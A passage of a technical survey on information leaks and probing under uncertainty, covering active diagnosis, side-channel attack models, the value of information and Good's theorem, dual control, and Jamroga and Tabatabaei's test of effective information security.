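
In another of their examples, testing for a fault can cause one. The system starts with a 50% chance of a hidden fault, and at each step the controller can wait or test. A test reveals, one step later, any fault that was already present. But a healthy system needs time to settle, and has a 50% chance of doing so at each step the controller waits. Testing it before it has settled causes a fault, and testing it afterwards unsettles it again.

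A test made after w steps of waiting causes a fault in a healthy system with probability 2⁻ʷ. The controller can never stop testing, because only the next test can reveal a fault that the last one caused. If it always waits ten steps, each test is 99.9% safe, but sooner or later one will cause a fault. If it waits one step before the first test, two before the second, and so on, a healthy system survives all the tests with probability (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, or about 29%. The system has a 50% chance of starting with a fault, so the probability that it never has one is about 14%.

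A controller that uses only the set of possible states cannot follow this method, because the set is the same before every test and so doesn't show how long to wait. Bertrand and colleagues prove that every such controller fails in this example, even if it makes random choices. Tracking the set is enough when safety doesn't matter, but safe diagnosis can also require counting earlier tests. If controllers are restricted to using only the set, the safe diagnosis problem becomes decidable again, although the known algorithm takes nondeterministic exponential time.

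### Choosing each query from earlier answers

Active diagnosis is about whether an agent can eventually be certain. An agent with time for only a few experiments may care more about how much uncertainty will remain after them. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, Köpf and Basin (2007) calculate the remaining uncertainty for attackers who try to work out a secret key from clues such as how long a device takes to respond.

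The attacker sends a message m and observes the response f(k, m), where k is the key. Each message divides the possible keys into blocks. Keys in the same block would produce the same response, so the attacker learns which block contains the real key. An adaptive attacker uses earlier responses to choose the next message. Köpf and Basin represent a strategy as a tree, with a branch for each possible response.

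In one example, an attacker must identify which of four keys is in use. The three possible queries separate key 1 from the rest, keys 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, or key 4 from the rest. The attacker first uses the query that separates keys 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. If the key is 1 or 2, the next query separates key 1 from the rest, and otherwise it separates key 4 from the rest. Two queries always identify the key. An attacker who had to choose both queries in advance could not guarantee this, because any two of the three queries fail to distinguish some pair of keys.

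One of their measures of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each key. They define Φ(n) as the expected entropy that remains after n queries if the attacker uses the best strategy of that length. With four equally likely keys, Φ(0) is 2 bits. A first query that splits the keys into two pairs leaves 1 bit, while one that separates a single key from the other three leaves (3/4) × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits, on average. The first split is better, so Φ(1) = 1. A second query chosen after seeing the first answer can then identify the key, so Φ(2) = 0. If both queries were fixed in advance, half a bit would remain on average.

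Calculating Φ exactly is rarely practical. The time for a brute-force search grows as |M| to the power rⁿ, where |M| is the number of messages, r is the largest number of blocks a message can create, and n is the number of queries. For 256 messages, two blocks and three queries, this is 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Köpf and Basin therefore also use a greedy method, which always picks the query that leaves the least uncertainty after that step. With 256 keys, this takes roughly 100 million steps. The greedy method may miss the best attack, so it can make a device seem safer than it is. It also has to list every key, which is impossible for keys of realistic length.

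They tested the approach on simulated arithmetic circuits with inputs of two to eight bits, and measured uncertainty by the average number of guesses an attacker would still need. When the circuit multiplies integers, its running time depends only on how many 1s the key contains. For an 8-bit key, one measurement reduces the average from 128.5 guesses to about 25.6. Further measurements don't help, because every message divides the keys the same way. For the more complicated finite-field circuits, one measurement reveals more than the number of 1s, and a second can reveal the rest.

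The number of measurements may also be limited. For example, an attacker can measure a session key only as often as the system reuses it (Backes and Köpf, 2008).

The key in Köpf and Basin's model stays the same throughout the attack, so a badly chosen query wastes a turn but doesn't limit what later queries can reveal. An experiment that changes the system can limit what later experiments reveal. Suppose the lamp on Moore's machine is off and states 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. The uncertainty about the starting state is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Either first input reduces this to an average of 0.67 bits, because there is a two-in-three chance that two starting states remain possible. Further inputs cannot reduce the remaining uncertainty.

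## When the probe costs the agent its plan

Low can track the possible states to see what it knows after each action. Before probing, it also needs to work out what it will still be able to do with the answer.

### Solving the two doors

In *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, Jamroga and Tabatabaei judge Low's prospects by whether Low has a surely winning strategy with perfect recall. A strategy σ permits one or more actions after every history h, a finite record of what has happened so far, with σ(h) = σ(h′) whenever h and h′ look the same to Low. It is surely winning if Low achieves its goal in every run where it takes only actions that σ permits.

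At the start, σ must permit the same actions whether or not High has armed. Permitting several actions at once can't help Low, because all the resulting runs would have to succeed. So only the six strategies from the original example matter.

| Low's strategy | Version 1, High idle | Version 1, High armed | Version 2, High idle | Version 2, High armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | Goal | Fail | Goal | Fail |
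| Open B | Fail | Goal | Fail | Goal |
| Probe, then A after "quiet" and B after "alarm" | Goal | Goal | Locked out | Locked out |
| Probe, then A | Goal | Fail | Locked out | Locked out |
| Probe, then B | Fail | Goal | Locked out | Locked out |
| Probe, then B after "quiet" and A after "alarm" | Fail | Fail | Locked out | Locked out |

Only probing and then opening the matching door gives "Goal" in both columns for a version, and it does so only in version 1.

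The same result follows from the sets of possible states. A set is winnable if a single strategy reaches Goal from every state in it. In version 2, {Idle} and {Armed} are each winnable, but {Idle, Armed} is not. The probe splits the combined set into {Quiet} and {Alarm}. Both are winnable in version 1, but neither is in version 2. Probing first gives Low a surely winning strategy only if every set that might remain afterwards is winnable. In version 2, each remaining set contains one state, so Low knows exactly what High did but still has no surely winning strategy.

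Low can also fail because the answer is irrelevant. In the banking example, an intruder who finds only the grandmother's maiden name on the blog can still try to log in, but no single attempt works for both of the names the mother might have. In version 2 of the doors, Low gets exactly the information it wanted but can no longer use it. The two cases count the same under effective information security because Low has no surely winning strategy in either.

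The original remark that Low may have to depart from "the successful strategy" to learn more makes more sense if "successful" means a plan that would have worked given what High actually did, such as opening door A when High was idle. If "successful" meant sure to win, Low would have no need to learn more. Low gives up a good chance of success to look for a better one, and comparing the two requires probabilities.

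### A probe that sometimes locks the doors

Suppose the probe always gives the right answer but then locks both doors with probability r, whatever High did. If r is above 0, Low has no surely winning strategy, so by that standard a probe that locks the doors one time in a thousand is as useless as one that always locks them.

Now let p be the probability that High has armed. Without probing, Low should open A if p is below 1/2 and B if it is above, which succeeds with probability max(p, 1 − p). With probing, Low succeeds whenever the doors stay unlocked, so its chance is 1 − r. Probing therefore pays only if

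1 − r > max(p, 1 − p), or equivalently r < min(p, 1 − p).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the chance that Low would have picked the wrong door without probing. At p = 0.2, opening A works 80% of the time, so probing improves Low's chances only if r is below 0.2. At p = 0.5, Low can accept a probe that locks the doors almost half the time, but at p = 0.01 even a 2% risk is too high.

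If the probe is unreliable, it is worth making only when the risk of locking the doors is much smaller. The noisy probe described earlier is right 85% of the time. At p = 0.2, Low should still follow the display, and would pick the right door 85% of the time if the doors never locked. The risk of locking reduces this to 0.85(1 − r), which exceeds the 0.8 chance of success without probing only if r is below about 6%. At p = 0.1, the noisy probe isn't worth making even if it never locks anything, because an "alarm" would raise the chance that High armed to only 39%, and Low would open A anyway.

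### A bold plan and a cautious plan

Most plans can partly succeed, unlike the doors, which either work or don't. Suppose Low can choose between a bold plan, worth 10 if no adversary is active and −20 if one is, and a cautious plan, worth 2 either way. If p is now the chance that an adversary is active, the bold plan is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p on average. Low should prefer it to the cautious plan if p is below 4/15, or about 27%.

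At p = 0.2 the bold plan is worth 4. A perfect probe that changes nothing would let Low use the bold plan 80% of the time and the cautious plan the other 20%, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Low should be willing to give up to 4.4 of that average to use the probe.

But suppose probing reduces the bold plan's success payoff from 10 to 4, perhaps because it uses up time the plan needed. The average payoff falls to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6, which is less than the 4 that Low could have had without probing. Probing is then a mistake, even if it has no fee and always gives the correct answer.

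| Chance of an active adversary | Best plan without probing | With a harmless probe | With the damaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The damaging probe is a mistake at p = 0.2 but a good idea at p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, Low would otherwise use the cautious plan, so it loses nothing when the probe weakens the bold plan. If the probe finds no active adversary, Low can then use the weakened bold plan. The probe becomes worthwhile at p = 3/14, or about 21%. So a more worried agent can have good reason to make a probe that a more confident one should refuse, even though the probe does the same damage in both cases.

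The general condition compares two averages. Let U(a, s) be the payoff of action a in state s, and let U′(a, s) be its expected payoff if Low probes first, including the effects of anything the probe changed. Let c be the fee for probing and k the answer. Then

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

is the value of choosing immediately, and

V₁ = Σₖ P(k) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | k) U′(a, s) − c

is the value of probing first. Low should probe if V₁ > V₀.

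It helps to separate what Low gains by knowing from what it loses by finding out. Let V\* be the value of getting the same answer with no fee and no damage, which means using U instead of U′ and leaving out c. The information is worth I = V\* − V₀, and the damage is D = V\* − (V₁ + c). Probing pays exactly when

I > D + c.

For the damaging probe at p = 0.2, I is 4.4 and D is 4.8. For the doors with a reliable probe, I is min(p, 1 − p) and D is r, which gives the condition found above.

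### What information is worth

The quantity I is the value of information. Ronald Howard gave a method for calculating it in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard was objecting to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's measure of information outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. If losing everything on the stock market is as likely as having whale steak for supper, learning of either event gives the same amount of information by this measure. Howard argued that no measure based on probabilities alone could show how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker, because it leaves out the consequences.

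He imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal any unknown quantity perfectly, and asked how much a decision-maker should pay for the service. That amount is the most that any real experiment about the quantity could be worth. In the example with the bold plan, a perfect probe is worth 4.4 at p = 0.2, while one that is right 85% of the time is worth 2.78.

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. If a clairvoyant told the company its own costs, the expected profit would rise by only 1/96. Learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96, because the company could then bid just below that bid, or stay out if it was too low. Learning both would raise it by 29/96, slightly more than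 the two separate gains combined.

The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs for the company, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs. Howard remarked, half-jokingly, that he had shown the payoff of industrial espionage. His calculation assumes that the rival's bid stays fixed while the company finds it out. That assumption works for a clairvoyant, but a rival who notices a spy may change the bid.

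Jamroga and Tabatabaei say Howard's idea inspired their view of leaks. They replace expected payoff with the attacker's ability to construct a damaging strategy. This means they don't need probabilities, but they also can't compare a small chance of damage with a large one.

### Good's theorem

I is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), after the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to act on probabilities based on more evidence. Good showed that free information cannot lower a decision-maker's expected payoff, and raises it if it might change the decision for the better.

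The table below illustrates the proof at p = 0.2. Each cell is a plan's payoff multiplied by the probability of the state.

| Plan | No adversary active | Adversary active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × (−20) = −4 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 2 |

Without information, Low has to choose one row, and the best total is 4. With information, it can choose the best cell in each column, which gives 8 + 0.4 = 8.4. Choosing by column can never give a lower total than choosing one row, because the best cell in a column is at least as large as every other cell in it. The same argument holds if the observation is imperfect, except that the columns stand for its possible results instead of the true states. There is no gain if one row is best in every column.

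In symbols, the proof shows that Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j), where g(k, j) is the cell for result k and action j. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can choose a separate tax system for each US state. The government can always do at least as well this way as with one national system, because it could choose the same system for every state.

The idea is older than Good's note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a similar argument in 1931, and to a note that Frank Ramsey left unpublished when he died in 1930. Leonard Savage also proved a version in 1954. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents a proof by Paul Graves that extends the theorem to observations that make something more likely without making it certain.

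Good's theorem has a counterpart for surely winning strategies. If an observation changes only what Low knows, Low can ignore it and act as it would have without it. Low therefore can't lose a surely winning strategy by looking, though it may gain one, as in version 1.

### How probes break its assumptions

The damaging probe is consistent with Good's theorem, which only compares two ways of choosing from the same table. The probe changes the table by replacing the 8 with 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Skyrms points out that the proof uses the same symbols for states and acts before and after the experiment. This amounts to assuming that the experiment doesn't affect the state in any relevant way and that the acts available afterwards are as good as those available before.

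His example of a broken assumption comes from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When they need it, Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, and Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The test was accurate, but it used up the only match. Version 2 of the doors has the same structure, as does any probe that uses time, fuel or money the plan needed. After such a probe, the agent no longer has acts as good as the ones it started with.

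Ahmed and Salow exclude these cases by counting an observation as free only if it takes no money or time and removes no opportunities. The probe in version 2 therefore isn't free, even if Low pays nothing for it. This keeps the theorem true but makes it less useful as advice, because Low has to work out how a probe will affect its plans before it can tell whether the theorem applies.

Other probes change the state they are meant to reveal. In the example from Bertrand and colleagues, testing a system that hasn't settled causes a fault. The test correctly shows whether there was a fault before, but the operator wants to know whether there is one now. This violates a separate assumption, which Ahmed and Salow state explicitly, that observing doesn't affect any event on which the success of an available act depends.

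If the event is something an opponent might do, a probe can break this assumption by changing the opponent's behaviour. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* identifies this as a main difference between competitive and ordinary decisions. Suppose that a probe finds no active adversary but provokes an idle one into acting with probability t. At p = 0.2, using the bold plan after "quiet" and the cautious plan after "alarm" is then worth 8.4 − 24t. If t is more than about 18%, Low does better using the bold plan without probing.

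An opponent's behaviour can matter even when the probe comes too late to influence it. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a choice between a black box and a white box, which a reliable predictor has already filled. If she expected the agent to look out of the window first, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely.

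If the agent doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by its original odds. Looking can't change what is in the boxes, and the weather is irrelevant, but the agent still learns something from having looked. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, in which an agent judges its acts by what they would cause. A security team might face a similar problem if an intruder chose where to hide by predicting whether the team would search.

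### When harmless information may still be bad

Some objections to Good's theorem apply even when the probe does no damage. The proof assumes that the agent will respond sensibly to what it learns, and that the agent knows this in advance. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner should avoid the experiment, even if it is accurate and uses no resources.

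Ahmed and Salow describe a less exotic case. An unmarked clock has one hand, which may point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A quick look narrows the direction to three neighbouring numbers, with the true one in the middle. The agent can buy a 60-cent bet that pays $1 if the number is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, each bet is worth 50 cents, so the agent should buy neither. If the hand points to 53, a look leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. The agent then values the "even" bet at 67 cents, buys it and loses. The agent buys the losing bet at every position, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents.

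An agent that knew its three numbers could avoid this by picking the middle one. But Ahmed and Salow reply that someone who glances at a blurry scene may not know exactly what the glance has ruled out. They admit that philosophers dispute this, and conclude only that the theorem is less obvious than it looks. The case seems to have limited importance for the probes discussed here, which display a definite word, but it could matter for someone judging whether a machine looks slightly wrong.

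Their other counterexample concerns people who dislike risk more than Good's assumptions allow. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Many people would rather win $5 million on 2 to 11 than $1 million on 1 to 11. But if both options also pay $1 million on 12 to 100, many switch to the second, which then pays $1 million for certain.

Now suppose these people can first learn whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, so anyone who then chooses consistently has to go against their original preference in one of them. If it is above 11, both options pay the same, so the information doesn't help. They would therefore prefer not to know in at least one of the choices. Under Savage's decision theory, which Good used, such preferences are irrational. Ahmed and Salow point out that some decision theorists defend them, but do not defend them themselves.

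They propose replacing Good's theorem with the weaker principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer. For example, it could program a computer to bet according to what a coin is made of, and never find out itself. Low could win in version 2 with a device that opened A if High was idle and B if High had armed, provided that the device didn't otherwise affect the doors. Low needs to go through the right door, and knowing what High did is only one way to achieve that. If Low has a plan that works in both cases, its action doesn't need to depend on what High did either.

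### Steering and investigating with one input

So far, Low has been able to choose between probing and acting, but someone controlling a machine often can't separate the two. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, named this problem dual control in 1960. His controller has to steer an uncertain process towards an objective while disturbing it enough to learn how it works.

A small example shows how finding out can conflict with achieving the goal. An object is at position 1, and the controller's goal is to move it to 0. An input of size u moves the object by u, but the direction is unknown, and the controller treats up and down as equally likely. After each step, the penalty is the square of the object's position.

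If the object is at x, an input of u gives an expected cost of ½(x + u)² + ½(x − u)² = x² + u² for that step. A controller that considers only the next step will therefore choose u = 0. It learns nothing, so it makes the same choice forever, at a cost of 1 per step.

Suppose that only inputs of size m or more produce a movement that the sensors can detect. An input of m costs an expected 1 + m² in the first step and reveals the direction. The controller can then move the object to 0 in the second step and keep it there at no further cost. Over N steps, doing nothing costs N, so probing pays if

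m² < N − 1.

With two steps left, the controller should accept a probe only if m is less than 1. With ten steps left, it should accept one whenever m is less than 3. On the last step it should never probe, because it can't use the answer.

Dynamic programming solves such problems in principle by working backwards from the last step. Let q be the probability that a positive input moves the object up, and let Vₙ(x, q) be the lowest expected cost with n steps left. If x′ and q′ are the position and probability after the next step, then

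Vₙ(x, q) = minᵤ E[x′² + Vₙ₋₁(x′, q′)], with V₀ = 0.

The first term measures how well an input steers. The second includes the benefit of what the input reveals, because q′ depends on u. An input that reveals something useful lowers this second term, and minimizing the sum balances that against any harm to the object's position. The controller therefore doesn't need a separate rule for when to experiment.

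Vₙ₋₁ is hard to compute because it has to cover every combination of position and belief that might arise. A table with 100 values each for x and q has 10,000 entries. If the machine had six physical variables instead of one, the table would have 100⁷ entries, or 100 trillion. With ten possible machines instead of two, the controller would also need nine probabilities instead of one to represent its belief. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes the exact optimisation as generally intractable. Researchers are still studying special cases, such as the one in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (2026).

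*A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) studies how to control a system without knowing which of two differential equations governs it, a problem very close to that of a hidden adversary. The paper converts this problem into a form that other optimal control methods can handle. On small problems, the resulting controller performs about as well as dynamic programming, and the method remains practical when there are several variables to control.

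Another approach is to plan for the worst case instead of the average. In a simulation from *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), the controller of an unstable system does nothing for the first three steps, because exploring isn't yet worthwhile. It then randomises its input for one step and quickly learns the unknown parameters. The system starts close to a path along which it is stable without control, so the controller loses little by waiting.

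Steering and investigating don't always conflict. An input has a dual effect if it changes how uncertain the controller will be about the system's state afterwards. In many standard models, inputs have no dual effect. If the controller has an exact model of how its inputs move the system, and its sensors are equally accurate everywhere, then an input shifts the estimate and the true state by the same amount and leaves the error unchanged. Probing is then pointless, and the controller can just steer. But if the sensors are more accurate in some places than in others, the controller can reduce its uncertainty by moving to where they work better, which may be away from its goal.

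*Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone trying to escape from another drone, which is equally likely to start to the east or the west. The escaping drone's camera faces the way it flies, so it can look for its pursuer only by flying towards a place where the pursuer might be. In the ideal plan, it turns briefly to check one side and then chooses its route based on what it sees.

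Krusniak and colleagues don't reward the drone separately for gathering information, so a glance counts only to the extent that it improves the escape. In *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) value an action by adding its estimated payoff to the value of the information it provides, and they also include its effect on what other agents will do later. Both teams rely on approximations. Krusniak and colleagues represent the possible situations with a limited number of random samples, but their planner still doesn't run in real time.

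## Judging a leak by what the observer can do with it

Testing for noninterference has the same result in both versions of the door example, although the leak helps Low in only one. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* proposes a different test, which compares what an attacker can achieve in the real system with what the same attacker could achieve in a copy that hides High's activity. If there is no difference, the leak does not harm the goal the system was built to protect.

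### A bank and two blogs

The telephone banking example comes from Jamroga and Tabatabaei's experience with a bank. An intruder who knows the customer's mother's maiden name can change the telephone number on the account, use the new number to reset the online password, and transfer the money.

In the model, the customer is High and the intruder is Low. High registers their mother's maiden name, which is A or B. High's grandmother's maiden name is C or D. High then writes a blog post that reveals the grandmother's maiden name in one system and the mother's in the other. Low can read the blog and try to log in with A or B.

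Both systems violate noninterference. If High registers A and D and publishes the grandmother's name, Low sees D on the blog. With High's actions purged, Low visits the blog and sees nothing. The same difference arises when High publishes the mother's name.

Only the mother's name gives Low a strategy that is sure to win, because the grandmother's name leaves both A and B possible. As with the doors, this assumes that Low acts after High has finished.

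### Effective security

Let Γ be the system's goal, the set of runs in which it does what it should. Jamroga and Tabatabaei call a system effectively secure if Low has no surely winning strategy for making Γ fail. For the bank, Γ contains the runs in which the intruder never gets into the account. The system with the grandmother's name is effectively secure, unlike the one with the mother's name.

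This doesn't show whether information is the cause. Suppose version 1 of the doors also had an open window that led to Low's goal from every state. Low could climb in without probing, so hiding High's activity wouldn't stop Low. To separate such flaws from leaks, Jamroga and Tabatabaei compare the system with a copy that has the same states and actions but lets Low observe less.

They first considered a copy in which every state looks the same to Low, but rejected it as too severe because Low may have legitimate things to look at, such as its own bank balance or files. Instead, they merge as few of Low's observations as noninterference requires. For example, merging "quiet" and "alarm" means that Low sees one display instead of two.

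The idealised system, Ideal(M), is the system M after a merging that meets two conditions:

- Ideal(M) satisfies noninterference.
- No merging that joins only some of the same observations would achieve this.

M is effectively information-secure for Γ if Low can force Γ to fail in both M and Ideal(M), or in neither. Histories that look alike in M still look alike after the merging, so every strategy that Low can follow in Ideal(M) is also available in M. Low can therefore never do better in Ideal(M), and M can fail the test only if Low can force Γ to fail in M but not in Ideal(M).

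### Building the idealised system

The construction first works out which states must look the same to Low:

1. Relate two states if a sequence of High's actions leads from one to the other.
2. Whenever two states are related, relate the two states that any given action of Low's leads to from them.
3. Whenever s is related to t and t to u, relate s to u.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until they add nothing new to the relation. The final relation is called the fixpoint. The analyst then merges the observations of all states it relates.

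For the doors, this relates Idle to Armed, Quiet to Alarm, and Goal to Fail, as the unwinding conditions did. Only Quiet and Alarm look different to Low, so the only observations to merge are "quiet" and "alarm". Merging them gives the repair described earlier, in which the probe displays "done" in both cases.

In the bank example, much more has to be merged. High's actions relate all the states before Low does anything. Logging in with A succeeds in some of these states and changes nothing in others, so the display after a successful login has to merge with the display before it. The 2016 paper merges only the names and the blank display, but in the corresponding diagram in Tabatabaei's thesis every state has the same label. The smallest sufficient merging therefore leaves Low unable to tell any states apart, which Jamroga and Tabatabaei had rejected as too severe.

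They prove that every system has exactly one idealised version. The proof uses the fact that the relation depends on the states and actions but not on what Low sees. If a merging produces noninterference, then by the unwinding theorem the states of the merged system fall into classes that satisfy output consistency, step consistency and local respect. Local respect puts each pair of states from step 1 in the same class, and step consistency does the same for the pairs that step 2 adds. Related states therefore share a class, and output consistency makes them look the same to Low. So any merging that produces noninterference must join every pair of observations that the construction joins.

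Those mergers are also enough. Once related states look the same, the relation itself satisfies all three unwinding conditions. The construction's merging is therefore part of every other merging that works, and there can be only one smallest. (The printed rule links two observations through at most one other, so longer chains require applying it repeatedly. The argument for uniqueness still holds.)

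The construction takes polynomial time because a system with n states has n² ordered pairs of states, and each round either adds at least one pair or stops. This bound doesn't cover the search for Low's strategy, which the test also requires. Games in which a player has only a partial view can be much harder to solve, such as the EXPTIME-complete game that Haar and colleagues used.

The same scheme could start from another property, such as noninference or nondeducibility. Jamroga and Tabatabaei leave open which of these properties always have a unique smallest merging.

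### The verdicts

The table applies the test to the doors and the bank. "Wins" means that Low has a surely winning strategy for getting in.

| System | Real system | Idealised system | Effectively secure | Effectively information-secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, version 1 | Low wins | Low doesn't win | No | No |
| Doors, version 2 | Low doesn't win | Low doesn't win | Yes | Yes |
| Version 1 with an open window | Low wins | Low wins | No | Yes |
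| Blog with the mother's name | Low wins | Low doesn't win | No | No |
| Blog with the grandmother's name | Low doesn't win | Low doesn't win | Yes | Yes |

In version 2, Low can learn what High did only by giving up its goal, so the leak adds nothing to what Low can achieve. The test needs no separate rule about probes to show this, because Low probes in the same run where it has to reach its goal. Evaluating a strategy therefore already includes any damage its probes do.

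The building with the open window passes because its leak is unnecessary. If the owner bricks up the window, the building becomes version 1 and fails. A building can therefore pass even if its leak would become harmful once the owner fixed other problems.

The verdicts in the bank example also depend on a detail of the model. A real intruder could try A and, if the bank refused it, try B. In the model, a wrong name changes nothing, and Low remembers only changes in what it has seen, not its own attempts, so it can't follow "A first, then B". A strategy that permits both names therefore has a run in which Low repeats the wrong name forever. If the bank allowed unlimited attempts and Low remembered them, Low could win without reading either blog, and both blogs would pass. The example makes more sense for a bank that blocks the account after one wrong answer.

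### When some actions are unavailable

Goguen and Meseguer's machine allows every action in every state, so Jamroga and Tabatabaei had to add two error states to the bank for moves made out of turn. They also extend their results to systems in which some actions are unavailable in some states.

In these systems, Low knows which actions are available to it, so states that look alike to Low must offer it the same actions. Merging observations can break this rule, so Jamroga and Tabatabaei first give Low each missing action as a move that does nothing, then merge observations as before. The idealised system is still unique.

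However, the extra moves can make Low stronger. Suppose the system's goal is to deliver a message eventually, and in some state the only available action is for Low to pass it on. The message gets through in the real system, but in the idealised one Low can prevent delivery by choosing to do nothing forever.

Jamroga and Tabatabaei state that this can't happen if the system has a safety goal, or if someone other than Low has an available action in every state. Tabatabaei's thesis replaces the second condition with the requirement that Low already have, in every state, an action that leaves the state unchanged. This requirement seems slightly too weak, because if that action differs between two states that look alike to Low, Low can't safely use it to wait.

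### What the test misses

The test counts a leak only if it lets the observer succeed with certainty. An intruder who reads the grandmother's name can still guess between A and B, and will get in half the time if the two are equally likely. A leak could raise the intruder's chance from one in a thousand to 99% without changing the test's result. In the door example, version 1 would pass if the probe were noisy.

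Jamroga and Tabatabaei assume the worst about what the attacker wants and remembers. But their test also requires Low to succeed whatever High does, which is the worst case for Low, not for the defender. A cautious defender would also worry about an attacker who succeeds most of the time.

Tabatabaei and Jamroga (2023) address part of this problem in *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret*. They point out that being almost sure of something is often nearly as good as knowing it. They measure uncertainty with the Hartley measure, the logarithm of the number of remaining possibilities, which doesn't require probabilities.

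Their example is a referendum on two proposals, in which a coercer wants to know how someone voted. In one system, the coercer considers all four combinations of votes possible, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. In another, the coercer can narrow the combinations down to two without learning either vote, for instance by finding out whether the two votes agree. Both systems satisfy a rule that the coercer must never know either vote, but only the first satisfies a rule that the coercer must keep 2 bits of uncertainty.

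The logic ATLH can express that a player has a strategy for keeping someone's uncertainty above a threshold or bringing it below one. It can express the same properties as an older logic with knowledge operators, and checking a formula is no harder in complexity terms, but some properties have exponentially shorter formulas in ATLH.

This accounts for partial knowledge but not for partial success, because a strategy still has to work every time. The Hartley measure also ignores how likely each possibility is. After a noisy probe, Low still considers both of High's choices possible, so its uncertainty by this measure is still 1 bit. But the logic can describe the conflict between probing and acting. It can express the claim that Low has a strategy for reaching a state where it knows what High did and still has a strategy for reaching its goal. This claim is true in version 1 and false in version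 2.

A second limitation of effective information security is that someone has to state the system's goal. The goal can be a functional requirement, a security requirement or both, and it can come from High, the designer or the owner. The owner who forgot about the bicycle in the yard would have to run the test again with a goal that includes preventing its theft.

Some harms don't fit into such a goal. Suppose the customer doesn't want strangers to know about her family. An analyst could define the goal as keeping Low out of the states in which it has read the post. But the idealised system has the same states, and Low can reach them there too, although it sees nothing when it does. The test would therefore show no difference, and the leak would pass. Jamroga and Tabatabaei distinguish information that agents want for its own sake from information they use as a resource, and they designed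 their test for the second kind.

Finally, the test compares Low's abilities only at the start. Suppose the probe sometimes locks the doors. Low has no strategy at the start that is certain to win, so the system passes. But if Low probes and finds the doors unlocked, it can open the right one and be certain of success. In the idealised system it couldn't do this, because it couldn't tell "quiet" from "alarm".

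In 2016, Jamroga and Tabatabaei were working on a version that would compare the attacker's abilities across all states, and Tabatabaei's thesis lists it as future work. To catch the leak in this example, the comparison would have to use everything Low considers possible at each point. If it started Low in the state Quiet, Low would know which door to open in both systems.

### Letting High choose its behaviour

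Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2015), in *Strategic Noninterference*, had already weakened noninterference from High's side. They reasoned that High usually follows some plan, so it needs to hide its activity only in the runs that the plan allows.

Tabatabaei's thesis gives the example of a health data centre that collects records from hospitals and answers queries from the public. While the centre updates its data, the query page shows "out of service". A user can sometimes work out from the time of an update which hospital sent the data, and then learn about that hospital by comparing answers from before and after. If the centre has to update immediately and keep the page open all day, it can't avoid the leak. But if it may take up to 24 hours to update and has to keep the page open for only 22 hours a day, it can avoid the leak by closing the page for an hour at a fixed time each day and making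 all updates then.

Strategic noninterference holds if High has a strategy σ such that every run under σ achieves High's goal and see(w) = see(purge(w)) for every sequence w that can occur under σ. High may choose to hide only some sensitive actions, in which case the purge deletes only those.

Without the goal, High could usually satisfy the definition by doing nothing. For safety goals, doing nothing is still enough if the others can't reach an unsafe state on their own, and Tabatabaei's proof for such goals uses this strategy. The property is more interesting when High has to act, as the data centre does. For goals written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing runs, Tabatabaei argues that no compact characterisation exists unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from finding a strategy that achieves the goal, not from hiding what High does.

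A stricter version assumes that Low knows High's strategy, σ. If σ forces High to take a sensitive action before a visible one, Low can infer the sensitive action from the visible one, so this version requires purge(w) to be possible under σ too. The extra requirement makes no difference in Goguen and Meseguer's kind of model if High is hiding all of its actions.

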